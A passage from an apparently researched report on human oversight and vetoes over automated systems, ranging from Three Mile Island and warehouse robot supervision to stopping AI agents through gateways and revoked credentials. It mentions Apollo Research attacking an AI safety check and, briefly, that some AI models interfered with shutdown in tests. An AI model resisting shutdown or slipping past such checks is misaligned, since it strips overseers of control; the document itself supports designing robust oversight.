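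People were also poor at finding the forecasts that most needed correction. They changed 60% of the forecasts with the largest errors and 64% of the rest, and made smaller changes to the worst ones. This is understandable, since they had the same facts as the model and never found out how the students had actually done. A planner who knows about a cancelled promotion that isn't in the model's data has a better chance of spotting a bad forecast.

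The Swiss students' preference for the algorithm is not unusual. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) challenged the idea that people generally distrust algorithms. In one of its experiments, according to Sele and Chugunova, 88% of participants preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's. Where staff are already willing to use a system, a veto can do less to increase acceptance, so it has to be justified by the mistakes it prevents.

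Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Telling people that an algorithm does learn can also make them more willing to use it. But like the tiny adjustment, this changes how people feel about the system without making its current output any safer.

### Willingness and justified reliance

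A person relies on a system justifiably if they follow it when it is right and step in when it is wrong. Willingness to use it is only part of this. Suppose software is right on 90% of routine yes-or-no decisions. A clerk who accepts them all is also right 90% of the time. A clerk who overrules a random tenth of them may feel more comfortable with the software, but is right only 82% of the time, because most of those changes replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

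More trust in the AI would help people who reject too much correct advice, but harm those who already approve nearly everything. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of aircraft identification with AI advice, found that members of the public rejected correct advice 45.1% of the time and cadets at the US military academy at West Point 44.4% of the time. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, so they would have done better to trust the AI more.

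Experience should correct both mistakes, but slowly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people changed their opinion of an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require. If a week of results should raise a planner's estimate of the software's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the planner would typically raise it to about 75%. People are therefore slow to trust a good system, and would probably trust a system for too long after it gets worse. They also draw the wrong conclusion if they see only some of the results, like the maintenance crew that opened only the pumps its machine flagged.

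The same study also gives evidence that trust leads to delegation. Participants who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were much more likely to hand decisions to it, which makes it more important that their beliefs are accurate.

Workers may also overrule a system for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a mathematical model of a worker who wants to appear skilled. If only highly skilled workers overruled the algorithm, doing so would mark someone as skilled, so less skilled workers have a reason to do it too, even when their own information is worse than the algorithm's. A planner who never changes an order may have trouble justifying their job. Where workers have this worry, a veto could make them less willing to delegate.

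### Evidence from AI agents

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed adults with AI experience about 45 uses of AI agents at home and at work. People who trusted the agent more, or had already used AI for the task, wanted more automation. In written answers, respondents often wanted the agent to do much of a task while a person kept oversight or final authority. This fits the argument that a veto builds trust, but a survey can't show that it does. People who already trust AI may be the ones who try it.

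Records of actual use are more informative. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can approve each action, let the agent act without asking, or interrupt it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users interrupt it in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%.

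Experienced users seem to move from approving the agent's actions to supervising it. They delegate more and step in more often, as one would expect if being able to interrupt the agent made them comfortable no longer approving each action. But users who disliked the agent may have left, which would make the remaining ones look more trusting. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and the product has improved over time.

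People can also delegate more because they are tired of being asked for permission, whether or not they have good evidence about the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to let through almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed.

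An approval rate of 97% could also mean that nearly all the requests were harmless. To test this, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command during a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own code, but the result shows that a working veto can provide little protection.

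The kind of decision seems to matter, because users rejected 39% of the plans that the same agent presented for approval. A plan comes up less often than a permission request and gives the user more to judge. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), which reviews earlier work on agents that book flights and make payments, reports that reviewing a plan works well when the plan is good and users stay involved. But it warns that a plan that only seems plausible can mislead users and undermine their trust.

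### Workplace claims

Workplace reports often describe people supervising AI but don't test what the supervision contributes. eWeek's *China Bets on AI and Robots to Protect Its Factory Edge* describes a cement plant in Wuhu where workers watch an AI model adjust production. Conch, which owns the plant, says the AI predicts the strength of clinker (the main ingredient of cement) with more than 85% accuracy, up from 70% for manual estimates, and has cut coal use on one line by 1%. These figures, if accurate, are a reason to use the AI, but they can't show whether the workers' presence made managers more willing to use it or whether anyone would stop it in time.

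Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who uses automatic approval for all his own coding, often in three or four sessions at once. When the agent reviews colleagues' code for him, he checks each review himself. He seems to decide how much to delegate by who would suffer from a mistake, which is sensible, but he is one enthusiastic user in a vendor's publicity.

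The chemical plant in Yokkaichi is a closer industrial example. But its operators had months of evidence about the AI as well as the power to stop it, so the effect of the veto can't be separated from the effect of the evidence.

### Widening authority after measured performance

A company can also expand an AI system's authority in stages, basing each step on measured results rather than on how comfortable people feel. Google took a similar path when it moved from using AI for advice on cooling to letting it control the cooling directly.

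Suppose an AI controller at first can only recommend a water temperature. If engineers check 3,000 recommendations and find none unacceptable, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of unacceptable recommendations is below about 1 in 1,000, provided conditions stay similar. They then let the controller change the temperature by up to 1°C, and after another successful test by up to 3°C. If results get worse, they return the controller to the previous stage.

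This works best for frequent decisions. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 3,000 decisions in less than 11 days, while software that places one bulk order a day would need more than eight years. Even the controller's record is weaker evidence than the number of decisions suggests, because decisions made five minutes apart are much alike, and 11 mild days in May provide little evidence of how it would perform in a heatwave.

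A veto can also make an AI system's record look better than its proposals were. Suppose the system proposes 10,000 settings, 35 of which would each spoil a batch. Operators block 30 of those, along with 10 that would not have spoiled a batch, and the other 5 get through. The plant's records show 5 spoiled batches. A manager who removed the veto because of that record could see 35, seven times as many. The company therefore has to judge the AI by what it proposed, for example by running the blocked settings in a simulator.

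Anthropic widened its agent's authority after measurements of this kind. Its "auto mode" replaces most permission requests with an automated check that blocks risky actions. In the experiment with the paid testers, the check stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw (89%), and the testers stopped only 6 that it missed. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the check by attacking it. The check missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team plans.

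The comparison was fair because it set the automated check against what people really do rather than against perfect reviewers. But Anthropic sells the product and ran or commissioned the tests, so an independent replication would be valuable. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Under staged delegation, people still need a veto, but only for situations the tests didn't cover.

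### A field trial

A decisive trial would give similar workplaces the same system, some with a veto and some without. A retailer could run one by randomly assigning its warehouses to three groups. Staff in the first group couldn't change the ordering software's orders, staff in the second could change or block any order, and staff in the third could change an order by at most 2%. The third group would test whether a nearly powerless control reassures people as much as a real one. All the warehouses would keep their emergency stops and the power to block recalled or illegal goods.

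Each month, the staff would decide which products the software orders and which they order by hand. The share of products they leave to the software measures delegation directly. If that share varies between warehouses with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the trial would need about 28 warehouses per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference.

The researchers would measure the cost of shortages and surplus stock across all products, including those that staff order by hand. Otherwise, a warehouse that delegated only the easiest products would look best. They would also run the software in the background for the hand-ordered products and compare its results with the staff's. This would show whether staff delegate the products that the software handles better than they do, as justified reliance requires.

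To test whether planners would catch a serious mistake, the researchers could insert a few absurd recommendations, such as an order for 10,000 units instead of 100, and set a separate limit to block any that planners approve. Supervisors shouldn't see how often each planner uses the veto, or some planners may use it to look skilled.

After six months, the retailer could withdraw the full veto from half of the warehouses that had it. If staff there still delegated as many products, experience with the software would have replaced their need for reassurance. If they took products back, their willingness to delegate would have depended on the veto all along. And if staff with the 2% limit delegated as much as those with the full veto, but only the full veto prevented costly mistakes, then acceptance of the software would be a poor measure of whether people can control it.

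## When the person is the weak safeguard

A human veto makes a system less safe if the person using it assesses the situation less accurately than the automation does. In 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, emergency cooling started automatically, as it should have. The operators misread the state of the plant and cut the cooling back, and the reactor core partly melted.

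### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

The plant cooled its reactor by pumping water through it under high pressure, which kept the water from boiling. The hot water gave up its heat in steam generators. A tank called the pressuriser, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, kept the pressure steady.

Shortly after 4 am, the pumps that supplied the steam generators with water stopped. The turbine shut down automatically, and control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear reaction. Radioactive material in the core kept giving off heat, at first about 6% of what the reactor had produced before the shutdown, so the core still needed cooling.

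| Time after the pumps stopped | In the plant | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | The reactor shuts down; a relief valve on the pressuriser has opened to lower the pressure | Alarms begin, and pass 100 within minutes |
| 13 seconds | The valve should close but sticks open | A light shows that the valve's power is off, so operators assume it has closed |
| 2 minutes | Pressure drops sharply, and two emergency pumps start by themselves, adding about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute | Operators see the water level in the pressuriser rising |
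| 4½ minutes | Water keeps escaping through the valve | An operator stops one pump and cuts the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
| 5½ minutes | Water in the reactor starts to boil, and the steam pushes more water into the pressuriser | The level rises further, so operators drain water from the system |
| 75–100 minutes | The main circulation pumps shake because they are pumping steam as well as water | Operators turn off all four |
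| 2 hours 22 minutes | The top of the core is already above the water | Operators close a backup valve, which stops the leak |

The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains why the operators thought the reactor had enough water. No instrument measured the level around the core, because the vessel was normally full. The operators inferred it from the level in the pressuriser, which was a good guide until steam formed in the reactor and pushed water up into that tank. As at La Porte, a familiar explanation fitted the reading they were watching, though the falling pressure should have made them doubt it.

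The operator who cut back the pumps, Edward Frederick, testified that he thought they were adding too much water and would soon fill the system completely. His training had taught him to prevent this, and the danger was real. NRC staff had studied cases in which pressure rose rapidly because a reactor system had no steam bubble to absorb the water's expansion. But most of those cases happened during start-up or shutdown, not while water was leaking out.

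The plant released little radioactivity, and the NRC reports no detectable health effects. If the operators had left the emergency pumps on, the accident would have been minor.

The reactor had stopped within seconds, so the right to stop it played no part in this. The operators instead used their right to disable protection, turning down the equipment that was keeping the halted system safe. A kill switch that cut power to everything would have done the same thing faster.

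### Making protection hard to cancel

In 1979 the NRC told plants in *Bulletin 79-06A* to revise their procedures so that operators would not override automatic safety features unless leaving them on would make the plant unsafe, for example by threatening the reactor vessel. Once low pressure had started the emergency pumps, operators had to keep them running until the plant met certain conditions. One was that a second set of pumps, which works at lower pressure, had been supplying enough water for 20 minutes. A companion bulletin specified more than 1,000 gallons a minute from each of those pumps.

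The alternative condition required at least 20 minutes of high-pressure pumping and water well below its boiling point. At Three Mile Island the operators cut the flow after two and a half minutes, and the water was boiling about a minute later, so the new procedure would have prohibited what they did. The procedure replaced operators' judgement of whether there was enough water with conditions they could measure.

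Before the accident, *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions*, a guide from the NRC's predecessor, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, had already recommended that a protective action started by hand go to completion and depend on as little equipment as possible. But someone still has to decide when the action is complete, and Frederick thought the pumps had already done enough.

Engineers later argued over who should end such an action. In *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action*, Heil (1986) describes how reviewers of IEEE 603, a US standard for nuclear safety systems, asked whether requiring an operator to act deliberately to return a system to normal prohibited the system from ever stopping itself. The committee clarified the wording. US regulations incorporate the standard's 1991 edition, according to the NRC's *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control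 Systems Important to Safety*.

Like a robot's emergency stop, this arrangement makes the protected state easy to enter and hard to leave. But a robot in its protected state stands still, while a reactor's protected state includes pumps running at full power.

### The 30-minute rule

Nuclear designers also avoid depending on operators at the start of an accident. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, calls for safety systems to start automatically for any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes, and then to keep the plant safe for about 30 minutes without human help. Engineers say the design gives "no credit" for operator action in that period, meaning their calculations assume that operators do nothing to help.

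In an invented example, a cooling system fails and a backup tank starts to supply water automatically. The tank lasts 45 minutes, and someone has to open a valve to a second tank before it runs out. Analysts estimate that operators need 18 minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and plan a response, and 5 minutes to open the valve. Under the rule, analysts can't assume that operators start opening the valve before minute 30. The operators therefore finish at minute 35, 10 minutes before the first tank runs out.

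If diagnosis would take 42 minutes, the analysis has to use that figure instead. Operators would finish at minute 47, two minutes too late, and the plant would need a bigger tank or an automatic valve. If someone has to walk to the valve, the analysis also includes the time to call and send them. ONR notes that International Atomic Energy Agency guidance suggests 60 minutes for such actions outside the control room.

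Regulators start the 30 minutes at different points. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association counts from the event that starts the accident, while ONR counts from when the control room learns that the safety system is needed. If a fault stays hidden for ten minutes, ONR's 30 minutes start ten minutes later. The rule applies only to the first diagnosis, so new information doesn't restart the 30 minutes.

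ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute figure did not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. It reflects the view that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident starts, when they are under stress and face many alarms. A precise figure would depend on the event and the plant. According to GlobalSpec's summary of the relevant standard, the US approach is to set criteria for minimum response times and use them to decide which actions a person may perform and which need automatic protection or a redesign.

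ONR recommends relying less on operators and restricting their control over safety systems, but not locking them out entirely. Operators may start a safety function before the automation does if they see the need, and they may step in if a safety system fails. But during the first 30 minutes, they should not be able to disable or reduce a working safety system while the signal that triggered it still indicates that it is needed.

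At Three Mile Island, such a lock would have kept the pumps running after Frederick tried to cut them back. But a lock that expired after 30 minutes might only have delayed the mistake, because the operators took more than two hours to close off the leak. More time helps only if people have information that could change their minds. The NRC's conditions were better in this respect because they depended on the state of the water. After the accident, plants also improved their instruments, controls and operator training.

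ONR allows exceptions for simple tasks. A crane driver can get credit for reacting within 30 minutes because they are already controlling the load, can easily see the few things that might go wrong, and always respond by stopping the crane. Most emergency stops in factories are like this. The 30-minute rule is meant for situations where people first have to work out what is happening.

### When the automatic action is wrong

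The main objection to locking in an automatic action is that the automation may be wrong. ONR prohibits operators from negating a "correct" safety action, but while the signal persists, the lock works the same way even if the signal is false. If a faulty sensor reports low pressure in a reactor that is already full, the pumps will keep adding water, which is the danger Frederick feared.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes how an automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly and contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Pilots knew too little about the system and hesitated or struggled to override it. The EDPS partly blames overreliance on automation. But the crews were trying to counteract the system, which was acting on a false reading from a single sensor, so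 a stronger lock would not have helped them.

Whether to lock an action so that operators can't cancel it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a safety function starts 100 times, 10 of them on false alarms. In the first few minutes, operators cancel 9 of the 90 real starts and 9 of the 10 false ones. If cancelling a real start does 1,000 units of harm and letting a false one run does 10, the operators' veto causes 9,000 units of harm and prevents 90. With these error rates, the veto prevents as much harm as it causes only if a false start is as harmful as a cancelled real one. Needless reactor cooling usually does far less harm than a melted core, but needlessly pushing an airliner's nose down near the ground can be as bad as anything the system could prevent.

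Designers can therefore prevent operators from overriding a safety function if running it needlessly does little harm. Designers can also require two of three independent sensors to agree before the function starts, and fit relief valves in case it runs too long. If the function itself could destroy the equipment, operators need to be able to override it. The NRC made such an exception in 1979 for danger to the reactor vessel. To use the exception well, operators need to see clearly what triggered the function and whether it is working.

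### Why people fail to step in

Operators at Three Mile Island intervened when they shouldn't have. More often, the person supervising an automated system doesn't intervene at all. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers often automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they didn't know how to automate. Those usually include watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

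Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. If the automation uses more variables than a person can follow, the person can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

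Taking over is also harder for people who rarely do it, such as plant operators who almost never have to step in for their AI controller. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. By that reasoning, two years without a fault is a poor reason for a company to cut training.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured the effect on attention in 1993. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines for faults, and they had to catch any faults it missed. Those whose system had constant reliability caught about 33% of the faults it missed, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability caught about 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

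In a second experiment, participants only had to watch for faults, and they caught nearly all of them. "Complacency" is therefore a slightly unfair word, since someone with three tasks has to neglect something, and it is sensible to neglect the one a machine seems to be handling. But people reduced their checking more than the system's reliability justified. A company that gives the supervisor of an AI controller a second job should expect the same result.

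AI advice can also mislead people who are paying attention. EDPS describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, some of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right in about 80% of cases when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Expertise helped, but even the most experienced radiologists did not judge the mammograms independently of the AI. The setting was artificial, since the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. In real use, wrong suggestions would be rarer, and radiologists might expect them even less.

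People may also recognise a problem and still not act. According to a Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites, pilots abort only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, such as those where the aircraft is too fast or too high. The crew is supposed to climb away and try again (a "go-around"), and unlike the riders who passed the trapped man on the escalator, pilots have practised what to do.

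Most unstable approaches end in a normal landing, and a go-around has risks too, so the figure doesn't mean that 97% of these decisions were dangerous mistakes. Many pilots also consider the limits stricter than necessary, and the foundation recommended reviewing them. But a pilot who breaks the rule and lands safely has one more reason to break it next time, and a minute before landing, an approach that will end off the runway may look much the same as one that will end safely. Factory supervisors learn the same habit when they ignore a warning and nothing happens.

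### One supervisor for 21 robots

A remote supervisor of warehouse robots has all these problems and must also divide attention between many machines. When a robot can't identify a box or find a way past an obstacle, it stops and sends a request for help. The supervisor looks through its camera from a control room, tells it what to do and moves on to the next request.

Robotics researchers use "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can supervise. A common estimate, which Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen and colleagues developed in the early 2000s, is

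fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working again. If each robot works for ten minutes and then needs thirty seconds of help, one person can supervise an estimated 600/30 + 1 = 21 robots. While the first robot works, the supervisor has time to help the 20 others before returning to it.

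The estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that robots need help one at a time, at regular intervals, and that the supervisor is busy every second. In practice, two robots will sometimes need help at once, and at other times none will. The supervisor can't use the quiet minutes to help robots that haven't stopped yet, so requests pile up during the busy minutes.

A standard queueing model shows how much this matters. The second column of the table assumes that requests and handling times vary randomly around the same averages. The third assumes that all the robots stop at once and each takes exactly thirty seconds to handle.

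| Robots per supervisor | Average wait for help | Wait for the last robot if all stop at once |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 95 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 14 | 36 seconds | 6.5 minutes |
| 7 | 11 seconds | 3 minutes |

Robots often stop at the same time because their faults share a cause. A wireless network may fail, a software update may make every robot misread the same floor marking, or a burst water pipe may block the main aisle. The estimate assumes faults are independent, so it is least accurate when the supervisor is most needed. A company could assign 21 robots to each person, see short queues for months and still have far too few people on the day of a bad update.

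Unusual faults also take longer to resolve. Suppose a robot has pushed a pallet half off a rack, and the supervisor spends five minutes working out how to move it without dropping the load. About eight of the other 20 robots will stop in that time. The supervisor may then rush the pallet request, which is the only one where a mistake could injure someone.

Switching between robots also takes time. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied how people supervise multiple drones, added waiting time to the formula, including the time before an operator notices that a vehicle needs help. If the supervisor needs fifteen seconds to understand each new scene before the thirty seconds of help, the limit falls from 21 robots to 14.

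All of these numbers depend on the robot detecting when it needs help. EDPS warns that a system may fail to recognise the limits of its abilities, or may have no way to hand over control even when it detects high uncertainty. A robot that has mistaken a sheet of plastic for open floor won't call for help. The supervisor would have to spot the mistake by watching all 21 camera feeds, with less than three seconds a minute for each, even if there were no requests to answer.

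A remote supervisor can keep robots productive, but each robot's scanner and brakes must still protect people nearby. If a robot can wait safely, a ten-minute queue costs money but doesn't hurt anyone.

### Blame without control

After an accident, investigators usually find a person who could in theory have prevented it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame despite having had little control over the accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the company that built it.

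Three Mile Island is one of her examples. The operators made serious errors, but the valve light showed only whether the valve had power, no instrument showed the water level around the core, and their training had prepared them for a different danger. Operator error, the first explanation, is true but leaves out most of what a plant would have to change to prevent the next accident.

Another of her cases is the death of Elaine Herzberg. An Uber test car hit her in Arizona in 2018 while its software was driving. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software failed to predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and reduced the crew from two people to one. The safety driver was watching a video on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

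The driver had some control and didn't use it, so she deserved some of the blame. But the company had relied on one person to watch a car that mostly drove itself, more than thirty years after Bainbridge explained why that wouldn't work. Punishing the driver might make the next one put the phone away, but it wouldn't make anyone able to stay alert for hours when nothing happens.

People can also be formally responsible without having the authority to act. EDPS notes that operators may not dare to override a system in case it turns out to have been right. In 2020, an external group advised the UK exams regulator on an algorithm that adjusted students' grades, but the group had no power to change how the regulator used it. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS also warns companies against adding a human to a decision just to deflect accountability.

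To judge blame fairly, an investigator can ask whether another qualified person could have prevented the accident with the same information, time and workload. If a robot's request sat in a queue for eight minutes while the supervisor helped others, another person probably couldn't have prevented it, and the manager who set the number of robots is more responsible than the supervisor. If the supervisor had left the desk without handing over, someone else probably could have. The test works only if the company records what the screen showed and how many requests were waiting. A log entry of "alert acknowledged" is much less useful, since the operator at La Porte acknowledged alarms that he later couldn't remember.

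### Workload limits, drills and seeded faults

A company that relies on a person as a safeguard should set the workload for the worst hour it plans for, not the average one. If a warehouse decides that no stopped robot may wait more than three minutes after a shared fault, each supervisor can oversee only seven robots, a third of what the fan-out estimate allows. Staffing at that level is expensive. It may be cheaper to have colleagues who can step in within a minute, or to prevent shared faults, for example by updating ten robots and watching them for a day before updating the rest.

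Monitoring shifts should be short. If attention declines after about half an hour, two supervisors could swap every 30 minutes between watching screens and active work, such as clearing blocked aisles. This costs little but requires a proper handover each time.

Drills help people recognise faults and practise taking over, but they can also teach the wrong lesson. The Three Mile Island operators had trained on a simulator but had never met the combination of falling pressure and rising water level that they faced in the accident. Their training had made them quick to stop the system from overfilling. A better drill would include misleading instruments, such as a light that shows the wrong valve position, and let operators discover that their first explanation doesn't fit. ONR also recommends that training for rare, urgent actions emphasise decision-making and the pressure of a costly choice.

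More practice at go-arounds would probably change little, since pilots already know how to do them. Airlines can instead promise not to penalise crews for going around, just as factories can promise not to penalise workers for needless emergency stops. Airlines can also let either pilot order a go-around.

Seeded faults test whether people notice problems during normal work. A company inserts a harmless fake fault, such as a recorded image of a robot about to hit a ladder, and sees whether the supervisor reacts. Airports have long done this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Seeding also makes faults less rare, which can improve detection. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

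The results let the company estimate how reliably supervisors catch faults instead of guessing. If supervisors catch 80 of 100 seeded faults, their true catch rate for faults of that kind is probably between about 72% and 88%. The company would then have to revise any analysis that assumed 99%, and it might need an automatic stop instead of relying on supervisors. The test is little help in estimating how often they would catch faults that nobody thought to seed.

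Seeding fake faults has risks too. A fake fault must never reach the real controls, and the system has to remove it at once if a real one occurs. If fakes greatly outnumber real faults, supervisors may dismiss a real emergency as another test, so they should have to respond to every alert the same way and learn only afterwards which were fake. Managers should use the results to adjust workloads and displays before using them to assess individuals. A supervisor who fears a bad score can raise the catch rate by stopping robots at the slightest doubt, and the company would then have to count needless stops as well.

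## Halting AI agents that act through business software

A supervisor who notices a faulty robot in time can stop it by pressing one button. Stopping an AI agent takes more steps, because the agent sends instructions to other systems, which keep following them after the agent has stopped.

Suppose a warehouse uses an agent to reorder stock through the purchasing system, book carriers to collect the goods, and release jobs to the robots through the fleet manager. At 2 pm a software update starts recording stock in cases of 12 instead of single items. The agent reads 20 cases of kettles as 20 kettles and orders more, and it makes the same mistake with dozens of other products. A buyer notices at 2:45, and a technician ends the agent's process at 3 pm. By then the agent has created 60 orders.

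### What continues after the process ends

| What the agent leaves behind | Why it still matters | What halts it |
|---|---|---|
| 45 orders that have reached suppliers | The suppliers are packing the goods | A cancellation that each supplier confirms |
| 15 orders in an outgoing queue | The purchasing system sends the next batch at 3:15 | A freeze on the queue |
| 12 carrier bookings | Trucks start collecting at 6 pm | A cancellation before each carrier's deadline |
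| 80 robot jobs to clear space for the new stock | The fleet manager gives them to robots as they become free | A freeze on the agent's jobs |
| A login valid for 90 days | Any program that has a copy can place orders | Revoking the login |
| A scheduler that restarts the agent | It treats the halt as a crash | Disabling the scheduler |

Perez considers this a general problem, because stopping an agent in one place may leave its activity running elsewhere. In this warehouse, ending the process leaves the orders, bookings and jobs in place, and the scheduler may restart the agent within minutes.

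### Containing the agent

Staff should contain the agent before anyone investigates the cause. That takes five steps:

1. Disable the scheduler and end the process.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials, including any sessions that are already open.
3. Block its network links to the purchasing system, the carriers, the fleet manager and the AI model.
4. Freeze the outgoing orders.
5. Freeze the robot jobs that the agent released.

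Several people can take these steps at the same time. If only one person is available, stopping the outgoing orders should come first here, because the next batch leaves in 15 minutes. Freezing the robot jobs lets each robot finish with the pallet it is carrying and then wait, so nobody has to recover 200 robots from the aisles. If a job endangers someone, staff need the zone stop or an emergency stop instead.

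The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to make sure they can always "pull the plug" on an AI agent immediately, according to Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. This may mean restricting network access and cutting the agent's link to the underlying model, as well as ending the process. The link matters because many agents are small programs that get their next step from a model in a supplier's data centre. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the advice to 20 August 2026 and notes that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

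The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity. If the agent in this warehouse used a buyer's login, revoking that login would lock out the buyer just when someone has to phone suppliers and cancel orders.

Short-lived credentials help because some software checks only whether a login has expired, not whether anyone has revoked it. If the agent's login lasts 15 minutes and a separate program has to renew it, stopping the renewals cuts the agent off within 15 minutes. An agent sending 60 orders an hour could send at most 15 more in that time, compared with nearly 130,000 under a 90-day login. This works much like the loss-of-signal rule for wireless pendants and has the same drawback, since a fault in the renewal program would halt all ordering.

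Someone also needs permission to take these steps. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that in May 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to decide, before deploying an agent, who can stop it. In the example, the buyer saw the problem but only the technician could act, and the agent created another 15 orders before the technician did so. The warehouse could give every buyer and shift leader a single control that triggers all five steps, and let only a few named people restart the agent. A needless press would delay some orders by perhaps half an hour, which matters little unless a carrier's deadline falls in that time.

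### Cancelling orders and reconciling records

Turner mentions no advice on orders an agent has already sent, so the warehouse needs its own plan. Buyers should start with the orders that ship soonest. Some of the 60 orders may be for products that were running low, but there may be no time to check. Suppose 50 are mistakes and 10 are needed. Cancelling a needed order costs 100 in delays, while letting a mistaken one ship costs 900 in storage and returns. For an unchecked order, cancelling therefore costs about 17 on average and letting it ship costs 750. Buyers should cancel everything due to ship within the hour and check the rest before deciding.

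The agent shouldn't do the cancelling. It would be working from the same faulty stock file, and it might cancel yesterday's correct orders too.

Orders and truck bookings also depend on each other. If staff cancel a truck before the supplier confirms that the order is cancelled, the goods will be ready with nobody to collect them. Once the goods have shipped, the buyer can no longer cancel and has to refuse the delivery, return the goods or sell them. Irreversible steps like this justify requiring approval beforehand.

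Staff then have to find out what the agent did. They compare its log with the purchasing system, the suppliers' confirmations and the carriers' bookings. These may not match, because the technician may have ended the process after it sent an order but before it logged the order. A buyer who assumes that order was never sent and places it again will get two deliveries. Giving every order a unique number lets the supplier recognise the repeat. For the robot jobs, someone has to walk the aisles and check where the pallets are.

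The agent's log is useful only if nobody, including the agent, can alter it. Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to keep transcripts of what agents do, along with access and network logs, and to make the logs impossible to change where possible.

### Conditions for restarting

The scheduler in the example would have restarted the agent with the same stock file and the same queue. A safe restart needs at least the following:

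- Someone has corrected the stock file and tested the agent on it without letting it send anything.
- The records agree, or staff have listed the differences.
- The agent has new credentials.
- A buyer has checked the frozen orders one by one, instead of releasing the queue.
- A named person has approved the restart.

After that, the agent could work under tighter limits for a while, for example with a buyer approving every order on the first day. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running agents only during office hours at first, when more people are watching, then extending to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The same schedule makes sense after a stop. Perez finds that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect how to return a system to service. ISO 13850 has for years covered at least the basics for robot emergency stops, requiring a deliberate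 reset and a separate start.

### A stop that doesn't need the agent's help

Telling an agent to stop is the simplest way to halt it and often works, but the model has to interpret that message like any other text. If the process has frozen, the message has no effect. An agent instructed to finish all open orders before closing might send the remaining 15 first. On long tasks, software may also compress earlier text to save space, and the NCSC warns, in Turner's account, that this can lose important constraints. It advises organisations to repeat critical instructions but never to rely on instructions alone.

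In controlled tests, some AI models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down. However likely that is in a warehouse, ordinary faults are reason enough to put the stop outside the agent. Another reason is that safeguards inside the model can be bypassed or may be too weak for riskier uses, according to the NCSC, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine.

One good design uses a gateway, a separate program between the agent and everything it can affect. The agent sends each request to the gateway, which adds the login credentials and forwards the request. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests proxies of this kind so that agents never see the credentials. Staff stop the agent by closing the gateway. Like a robot's separate safety controller, this shutdown works whatever the planning software does, provided the agent isn't permitted to change the gateway's settings.

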